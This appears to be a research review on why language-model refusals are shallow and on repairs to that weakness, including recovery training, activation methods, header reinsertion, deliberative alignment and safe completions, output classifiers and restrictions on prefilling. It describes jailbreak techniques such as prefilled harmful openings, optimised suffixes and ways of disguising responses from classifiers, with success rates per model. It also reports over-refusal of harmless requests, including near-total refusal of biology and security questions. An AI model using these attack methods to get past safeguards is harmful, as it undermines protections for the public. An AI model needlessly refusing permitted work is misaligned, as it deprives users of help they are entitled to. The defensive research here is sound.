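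| Training | Attack success, completion test (%) | Attack success, coding test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0 | 86.0 |
| With recovery examples | 25.0 | 88.0 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0 | 28.0 |
| With both | 4.0 | 21.5 |

Recovery examples helped greatly in the completion test but not in the coding test. DPO with the same refusals and harmful answers left the coding rate at 87.5 per cent, so exposure to harmful answers was not enough. These results support the idea that a model refuses late in a response only if it has learned to refuse at that point. They also suggest that late refusals matter because some requests look harmless until the answer is under way.

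Because a model that stops late might already have given harmful details, Yuan and colleagues rescored the responses more strictly, counting any harmful step as a successful attack. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8 to 9.5 per cent, so the model usually stopped before giving such details.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, see a different gap in ordinary training, which is that DPO stops strengthening refusals too early. Let a be the change in the log-probability of the refusal since training began, and b the change for the harmful answer. DPO multiplies its update by

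e^(βb) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb))

With β = 0.1, a = 10 and b = −50, this weight is about 0.0025. The harmful answer has become much less likely, perhaps mainly because its opening has, and DPO now does almost nothing to make the refusal more likely.

Their method, DOOR, separates the two aims by training refusals after bad starts with a constant weight of 1 and penalising the harmful answer. A variant gives more weight to the refusal tokens that safety training makes much more likely, such as "Sorry". They report that both versions made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B more robust to prefills, optimised suffixes and attacks spread over several messages. The argument about weights treats a whole response as one choice and leaves out the bad starts, so it explains why refusals keep getting stronger but not why the model recovers from a bad start. DOOR also changes two things at once, so it is a weak test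 of any single cause.

### Recovering in the middle of a response

Lyu and colleagues found that recovery training protects a model less when harmful text appears after part of a refusal. If the cause is a tendency to continue the current text, the model should learn to recover at any point where it sees harmful text. Their method, adversarial safety alignment, searches each training example for the worst such point.

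The program inserts 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random places in a refusal. At each place it uses the average log-probability per token to measure how much more likely the model is to continue the harmful text than to restart a refusal. It then trains the model to refuse from the place where this difference is largest. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training | 25 harmful tokens at the start (%) | 100 at the start (%) | 25 after part of a refusal (%) | 100 after part of a refusal (%) |
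|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from the worst place | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Each method worked best where its training examples had put the harmful text, although both helped elsewhere. After training on the worst places, the model resisted 100 harmful tokens much better when part of a refusal came first. The model may have learned to return to that partial refusal, which gave no measurable protection before this training. Alternatively, the training examples may seldom have put harmful text at the very start.

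The method also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5 to 2.5 per cent on 200 requests. But that comparison was with the original model, which had received no extra refusal training, so it does not show that the inserted passages caused the improvement.

### Linking recognition to refusal

If a model recognises harm but fails to act on it, training should try to make the harm and refusal signals appear together. HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning the model's activations. Let p(harm) be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and p(refusal) the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the template. For a harmful request, the training minimises

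max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

The margin m sets how strong each signal should be. Suppose m is 0.5 and a bread request under a lesson heading has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar formula pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC applies the same terms to the average activations over the first 32 response tokens, where harm signals can return after an attack has suppressed them in the prompt.

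In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HARC cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0 to 9.2 per cent. Plain fine-tuning on the same requests cut it only to 15.7 per cent and caused far more needless refusals. HARC barely changed the average score on five tests of general ability, which went from 66.8 to 67.0 per cent. These results fit the recognition view, but the comparison does not isolate the link between the two signals. Unlike plain fine-tuning, HARC also penalised changes to responses to harmless requests, using a KL term, and this may explain part of HARC's advantage. HARC's formula also strengthens each signal separately on requests that the developer has labelled harmful, so it does not tie one signal to the other.

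HARC did least well on coding tasks that hid a harmful request. Their success rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 per cent, while that of each of the other three attacks fell to 6 per cent or less. The model's activations for these prompts were close to those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training has little effect there because its gradient is proportional to the existing signal. But for an activation of length |h| at an angle θ to the direction, the gradient of the cosine has size

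sin θ / |h|

This is largest at right angles, when the signal is zero. A more likely reason is that the training data did not include the coding prompts. Learning to refuse requests that it represents as harmful will not make a model refuse prompts that it treats as ordinary programs.

### Putting the assistant header back

Any-Depth Alignment tests whether a model can still refuse after it has started a harmful answer, without any new training. About every 100 tokens, the program copies the text so far and adds the assistant header to the copy. This header is the template tokens that normally come just before a response. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the program stops the real response. Otherwise, the program discards the copy and the response continues.

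This raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusal rate after 500-token harmful starts from at most 1.3 per cent to between 79 and 94 per cent on four test sets. Zhang and colleagues report a rate above 95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 with starts of the same length. The model's weights had not changed, so it must already have been able to refuse at these points.

A second version applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted header and stops the response if the probe detects harm. In Gemma, it caught at least 99.7 per cent of the harmful response openings that were 500 tokens long. Probes on the header were more accurate than probes on the latest token of the response in every model family tested. Inserting just the word "assistant" also worked well, but a line break was less useful, so the pause alone does not explain the result.

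The difference between recognition and refusal was clearer in a small DeepSeek model. Reinserting the header often failed to make it refuse, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. This supports the view that a model's activations can contain information about harm that does not determine what the model writes. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled conversations, and the model had already processed a long harmful answer by the time of the test, so the probe's success does not show that the model recognised the harm in the original request.

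Zhang and colleagues also say that recovery training causes many more needless refusals, but in their Gemma results the recovery-trained model refused 12.8 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 14.0 per cent for the original. The header probe wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent, but that figure apparently leaves out the original model's refusals, so users would see more than 0.4 per cent of harmless prompts refused.

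### Deciding before the reply

*ShallowDefend* accepts that a few early tokens decide the response and uses them to state an explicit decision. The model first assesses what the user wants, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and only then replies. During reinforcement learning, a simple rule checks the label against what is already known about the conversation. A second version also lets the model choose a safe redirection, and uses another model as the judge. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on scripted conversations in which a harmful request develops over several messages.

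To test whether the label affects the reply, they overwrote it in 104 conversations. When they forced "refuse", even models given the instructions but no new training gave safe replies every time. Forcing "comply" made those models much less safe. This fits the first-words view, since an early commitment changed the rest of the response. But the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones after a forced "comply", so training had also changed how they replied after the label.

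The researchers then forced "refuse" and prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its protection more gradually, but with longer prefills the trained Qwen model was barely safer than the untrained one.

Removing the decision line from the method did more damage than removing the assessment. A Llama model trained to assess requests without writing a decision was less safe than the original model against human-written attacks. This suggests that identifying harm protects a model only if something connects that identification to the reply, although a written assessment is not the same as an internal harm signal.

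### Different training, different computation

These repairs also train the model in different ways, which can change how it computes a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods and looked for the refusal circuit, the set of attention heads and other components that cause the refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

Llama's circuit relied mainly on attention heads after ordinary fine-tuning. After ORPO, the method related to DPO, it relied mainly on feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Qwen's circuit relied mainly on feed-forward layers under all three methods, so the components involved depend on both the training method and the model. The comparison is inexact because ORPO needs a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt, which required a different training set.

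The same method for strengthening refusals can also have opposite effects on two models. When Chua and colleagues combined HARC with DPO, the average attack success rate fell from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rose from 13.3 to 26.0 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### The cost in harmless requests

Changes in log-odds give a rough way to tell whether a repair helps a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more overall. If a repair raised the log-odds of refusal equally for all requests, the log-odds of attack success would fall by as much as the log-odds of refusing harmless requests rose. The table makes this comparison for several repairs, all with XSTest as the harmless set. For *ShallowDefend*, it uses the version with the simple rule and counts every unsafe response as a successful attack.

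| Repair and model | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Change in log-odds of attack success | Change in log-odds of harmless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa, Llama 3 70B | 70.6 to 8.8 | 18.8 to 64.0 | −3.2 | +2.0 |
| DeRTa with harmless examples added, Llama 3 70B | 70.6 to 13.2 | 18.8 to 18.0 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| Plain refusal training, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 to 15.7 | 10.9 to 23.9 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
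| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 to 6.7 | 10.9 to 48.8 | −2.4 | +2.1 |
| HARC, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 to 9.2 | 10.9 to 3.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| *ShallowDefend*, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 to 9.6 | 10.0 to 20.4 | −1.8 | +0.8 |

By this measure, most of DPO's improvement could come from a general increase in refusals. DeRTa did somewhat better, and HARC reduced both kinds of error. The studies used different attacks and judges, so the rows are comparable only within a study. An average over several attacks can also hide large differences between those attacks.

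Yuan and colleagues removed nearly all of DeRTa's extra refusals of harmless requests by adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data. They tested on the remaining XSTest prompts, which were of the same kinds, so the improvement may be smaller on other harmless requests. Even without the added prompts, DeRTa hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks, with an average score of 81.4 compared with 81.9 for ordinary refusal training.

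Neither training on general abilities nor good scores on ordinary tests guarantee that a model will handle borderline requests well. *ShallowDefend* kept nearly the same average on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests left out the chat format and therefore the assessment. On XSB, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 30.0 to 54.4 per cent.

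### Attackers who adapt

Defences that resist fixed attacks often fail against people who adapt their attacks to the defence. *ShallowDefend* notes that human testers still defeat models that score near-perfectly against single-message attacks.

Yuan and colleagues tried to anticipate one such adaptation by prefilling DeRTa's response with an apology followed by an agreement to answer. The model remained safe on every request tested. However, they used a single fixed text rather than searching for weaknesses in the repaired model, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks may still succeed. Chua and colleagues tested only static attacks and treat adaptive ones as a separate problem, but they found that someone able to retrain the model could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

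Lyu and colleagues reply that they aimed to identify a mechanism, not to offer a finished defence. That is reasonable, since a repair can provide evidence about one cause without blocking every attack. An adaptive test would still help explain the failures, because an attack that succeeds after a repair may depend on a different cause.

### Which results separate the explanations

The recovery training of Qi and colleagues provides one way to separate the effect of an opening from the other effects of an optimised prompt. After this training, prefilled harmful starts led to harmful answers for 2.8 to 4.5 per cent of requests. If a suffix worked only by producing such a start, its success rate would be

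P(start) × P(answer | start) ≤ 0.045

The measured rate was 18.4 per cent. The suffix must therefore have either done more than set the response's opening or produced an opening unlike those in the prefill test. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes still matter after a prefilled opening, which supports the first explanation. The second remains possible because many searches aim for a phrase of agreement, whereas the recovery examples began with harmful content.

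The coding tests distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to act on it. HARC strengthens the refusal signal for requests that the model represents as harmful, and it helped little with coding prompts that the model represented much like harmless ones. DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse at any point in its answer, helped far more. The two methods were tested on different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results fit the idea that these prompts hide the harm until the model starts to answer. A lesson heading could also hide the harm if it changed how the model read the request, or it could leave the harm signal intact and only make an apology less likely.

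Any-Depth Alignment fits three of the explanations. The inserted header may bring back refusals because safety training mostly affects the start of a response, because the header collects information about harm, or because it marks a new turn by the assistant. Researchers would need to vary the header's position, the harm signal and the role independently to tell these explanations apart.

The result of the completion test for DeRTa also fits more than one explanation, because removing the chat template removes both the role markers and the evidence that the text is a chat. Although training on late refusals taught the model nothing specific about roles or kinds of document, it cut attack success in that test to 4 per cent, so a repair can compensate for a failure without correcting its cause.

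## Refusals in reasoning models and deployed products

Much of the research on refusals has used models that start answering with the first token they write. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which users often cannot see, and then answers. Companies also run separate programs that check conversations. With either addition, the first words of the answer no longer determine the outcome alone, although a prefix in the prompt can still affect the reasoning.

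### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why ordinary safety training fails. A model has to respond without time to work through difficult cases, and it has to infer the rules from labelled examples because the training doesn't include the rules themselves.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series models, addresses both problems. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, a program puts the relevant part of the written safety policy in the system message and records the model's reasoning and answer. OpenAI then removes the policy and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access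 to the policy.

In one published example, a user encoded a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, the o1 model decoded the request, wrote that the user seemed to be tricking it and considered the policy. It then refused. Unusual forms of request often get past safety training that did not cover them, but here o1 had decoded the request into an ordinary one before answering. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

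Reasoning also makes the opening harder to change. In the invented bread model, a fixed addition to the logit of "Lesson" had little effect when that opening started out very unlikely, as it would be after reasoning that ends in a decision to refuse. To have much effect, a prefix then has to change the reasoning as well:

P(target opening) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(target opening | reasoning)

If the prefix makes the model conclude half of the time that the recipe is allowed, and the model then begins its answer with "Lesson" in 90 per cent of those cases, the target opening has a probability of at least 0.45. With reasoning, the model therefore decides earlier, but the prefix can still influence the decision.

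Training on safety reasoning may also leave some of a model's earlier behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six chat models on reasoning written by larger models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe response on a single attempt produced safe responses in most of the eight samples. The unsafe responses were closer than the safe ones to what the model would have written before fine-tuning, as measured by KL divergence and last-token activations.

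Pathmanathan and Huang chose whichever of the eight responses had activations that least resembled those of the earlier model. This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks. Scores also fell by 7.6 per cent on mathematics problems and 11.4 per cent on a knowledge test, though Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of general ability as minimal. Similarity to the earlier model's activations predicts harm but does not show where it came from, because a response that never discusses safety would also be easier for the earlier model to predict.

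### Whether reasoning makes a model safer

The three safest models in the largest comparison so far all reason before they answer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families on five sets of harmful requests, with 56 attack techniques. They ranked each model by its results under the most damaging version of an additional attack, and the top three were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

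The ranking cannot show that reasoning was the cause, because the developers also used different data and safety training. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a fairer test. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on SorryBench, one of the five sets, without the additional attack.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, counting only the answer | Reasoning on, counting the reasoning too |
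|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe. By that rule, reasoning made the models less safe on average. Most of the gap disappears if only the answer counts. Harmful text in the reasoning matters if users can read it, but it does not show that the model failed to refuse.

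In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang tested nine models and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. When Qwen3-8B had reasoning on, the success rate of optimised suffixes on AdvBench rose from 0.8 to 9.2 per cent, and that of AutoDAN, a search that produces readable prompts, from 22.9 to 40.2 per cent. The judge's instructions included an example in which harmful reasoning was part of the answer, so some of the increase may again come from harmful text in the reasoning rather than in the final answer.

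Yang's other comparisons are less informative. Optimised suffixes succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and 39.0 per cent of the time against a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. These are different models, and the imitation training may itself have weakened the refusals. Learning to reason about mathematics and code does not teach a model to reason about a safety policy, and Li and colleagues found that similar training raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 7.9 to 58.6 per cent in one test.

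Yang also found that about a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes. A model may therefore supply an educational frame in its own reasoning and then answer within it, which would fit the view that models respond to the expected kind of text, but the count needs a comparison with safe responses. About 80 per cent of the harmful responses contained a phrase from a list of refusal wording, which Yang took as a sign that the models knew the requests were harmful. A match is poor evidence of this because the list included "never", "is not" and "Hello!".

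Reasoning protects a model more clearly when someone else has written the start of its response. Li and colleagues had a model write short passages that imitated the start of cooperative reasoning, and put them either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the response. At the end of the message, the strongest version raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points with reasoning off and 2.8 with it on. At the start of the response, it raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points. Under this attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2 per cent of AdvBench requests with reasoning off and to none with it on.

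The difference between the two positions also suggests that models don't identify the speaker by style alone. If they did, the passage should have worked about as well in the user's message. Only template tokens separated the two positions, so the real assistant marker must matter a great deal, at least for these passages. Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect from imitation reasoning in a user's message, but their text also argued for complying.

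Imitation can also strengthen refusals. Yang added the model's own reasoning marker to the user's message, followed by a statement that it would first check whether the request was safe. With this addition, AutoDAN's success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 40.2 per cent to zero. Yang did not report how often the model then refused harmless requests.

### Steering a model that reasons

If a model's decision to refuse depends partly on its reasoning, changing the refusal signal in its activations should be less effective when the reasoning stays the same. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They computed a refusal direction from the activations at the end of the request and used it to push the model's activations away from refusal.

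| Activations changed while the answer was written | Reasoning | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0 |
| Yes | Original | 39 |
| Yes | None | 70 |
| Yes | Rewritten under the change | 94 |
| No | Rewritten under the change | 48 |

The original reasoning evidently helped the model refuse, since the change worked better without it. The text of the reasoning can also lead the model to comply. In the last row, the model answered nearly half of the requests when given the rewritten reasoning, even with no further change to its activations.

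An optimised prefix is already in the prompt when the model starts to reason, so it most resembles the case in Yang and colleagues' experiments where the model rewrote its reasoning. A prefix that makes compliance slightly more likely could change the reasoning, which would then make compliance more likely still. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues changed activations directly and did not test prefixes. They also used only one small model, although Winninger had likewise found that removing a single direction had a limited effect on the larger Qwen3 models, which also reason.

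### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still taught a model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training keeps the reasoning about a policy but rewards the model based on the content of its answer. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI use a technical question about igniting fireworks material to illustrate the problem with the earlier approach. The older o3 model fully answered a neutral version but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the technical figures even from the neutral version, and suggested safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead.

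OpenAI accordingly changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. The model can explain in general how car thieves work, but it should not give detailed or targeted help. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

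Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, a limited answer can earn the most. Suppose a full recipe from the bread model scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a general explanation of baking scores 0.7 and 1, and a polite refusal with suggestions scores 0.4 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.7 and 0.4. Calling the request a lesson does not change what the recipe enables someone to do, so the full recipe should still earn nothing, even with a disclaimer in front of it. The student gets the general explanation, whereas a model that can only comply or refuse would have to give the full recipe or nothing.

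This may also make safety less dependent on the opening. A safe explanation and a dangerous one can start with the same sentence and differ only in the later details. By Young's argument, training should then produce a stronger signal at those later tokens, because they still affect how harmful the response is. Yuan and colleagues did not measure this or test optimised prefixes, so it remains a prediction.

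A controlled experiment compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the version trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intention was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among released models, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, though those models differed in many other ways.

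GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious, an improvement that a count of unsafe answers would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Safe completions also make disclaimers a poorer sign of safety. A bare refusal scored lowest on the helpfulness scale, and a response with only safety information scored second lowest. A model can therefore score well by leaving out dangerous details and explaining the rest, with or without a disclaimer. If a prefix removes the disclaimer from such an answer, the answer may be no more dangerous.

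### A decision outside the model

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the response. Either can stop a response whatever its first words are. The user receives a harmful answer only if the model writes it and the classifiers miss it:

P(answer received) = P(answer written) × P(missed | answer written)

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its first system of this kind cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, so it missed about 5 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the bread example, a classifier that missed 5 per cent of recipes would cut the probability of a full recipe from 0.57 to about 0.03, roughly what it was without the prefix.

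Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai. They also increased the computation required by almost a quarter, and attackers found ways to disguise a response so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt.

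In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt. It checks new tokens in batches while the model writes, so a response that starts harmlessly can still be stopped later. Human testers tried to find attacks that worked on more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the result is only weak evidence of improvement.

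The final system first applies a linear probe to the model's activations, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced them. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. This design uses the harm signal in the activations even when that signal fails to make the model refuse. Training averages the probe's score over several neighbouring tokens, so one unusual token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

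In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final system and no attack that worked on all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges in real traffic and added about 1 per cent to the computation required. These results cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the main test defeated an intermediate version on all the questions, using automated tools and much effort. A search that accounts for the classifier may therefore still succeed, but it has to do more than change the opening.

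### Who can set the start of a response

Companies can also stop users from writing the start of a model's response. Li and colleagues warned in January 2026 that interfaces that let users do this were a serious weakness. When the researchers supplied an opening, attack success on AdvBench rose from below 2 per cent to between 60 and 84 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and two Gemini 3 models. It stayed below 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

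The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reflects resistance to this opening, because Anthropic's interface supported prefilling for that model. The low figures for GPT-5.2 and Grok are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues adapted the same message format for these models, but the services may not have treated the supplied words as the start of the response. Resistance to one kind of opening may also not extend to others, since the longer harmful openings that Zhang and colleagues used had prevented most refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.

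Anthropic once recommended prefilling for controlling the format of a response, though only with extended reasoning switched off, but has since withdrawn it from its newer models. The software company Agno noted in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that both models return an error if a developer tries prefilling, and that their reasoning is always on.

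For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service checks whether a developer has changed the conversation that came before a piece of the model's reasoning. If so, it returns an error or, at the developer's choice, removes the reasoning. The stated aim is to stop others from copying Claude's abilities, not to protect refusals, but the check also makes it harder to place real reasoning in a false context.

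DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral also offered prefilling at the time of the January study. Anyone who runs an open model controls the whole template, so the model's developer cannot withdraw prefilling. Withdrawing it also does not stop an optimised prefix, because the prefix is part of an ordinary prompt.

### Results for recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results with their new models, often in a safety report called a system card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attacks seeking forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods and says it also holds on longer tasks. These percentages do not measure how often the model refused harmless security requests.

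For Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, Anthropic found no evidence of an attack in its most severe category. It expected the model's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests about computer security, though fewer than Fable 5's classifiers blocked at launch. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more susceptible to prefills, so the company still tests for this weakness in models whose users cannot prefill.

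A product can refuse requests often even when its underlying model rarely does. Anthropic says Fable 5 very rarely refuses needlessly on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. Separate classifiers also block requests, some of which go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated at launch that this would happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Specialists saw far more interventions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. It also refused about 35 per cent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. An average over all users can therefore hide most of the effect on biologists and security researchers. Companies choose their own test attacks and definitions of severity, so their results can't be used to rank models from different companies.

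### What optimised prompts show about ordinary use

An attacker who has found an optimised prefix can use it repeatedly, but ordinary users are unlikely to type the same string. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for categories of natural requests that often lead to bad responses. A category might be "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles".

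The importance of a category depends on how common it is:

expected failures = number of requests × share in the category × failure rate

If a service receives 10 million requests, 0.1 per cent of them belong to a given category, and the model fails on 2 per cent of those, it will fail 200 times. A garbled string that makes the model fail every time, but has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ as text, would cause practically no failures unless someone searched for it.

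Rahn and colleagues tried two ways to search for categories of requests that lead a model to break a given principle. To score a category, one model writes many requests that fit it, the model under test answers them, and a reward model rates how badly each answer breaks the principle. The first method uses reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes high-scoring categories. The second collects the individual requests that drew the worst answers, asks a strong model what they have in common, and then tests related categories. A filter steers both searches away from requests that openly ask for bad behaviour.

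The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal acts. Both searches found worse categories than random sampling with the same number of requests. In one case, questions about future technology were much more likely to produce claims about AI ruling humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A question's language and the layout it requests can therefore change the content of the response even when nobody is attacking the model.

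The method looks for the categories where models perform worst, so its results do not estimate how often models fail overall. It also tested general conduct rather than refusals of dangerous requests. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether educational formats displace warnings in everyday use, by comparing ordinary questions about medicines with requests for worksheets on the same facts and counting how often the answers to each omit a warning that the reader needs.
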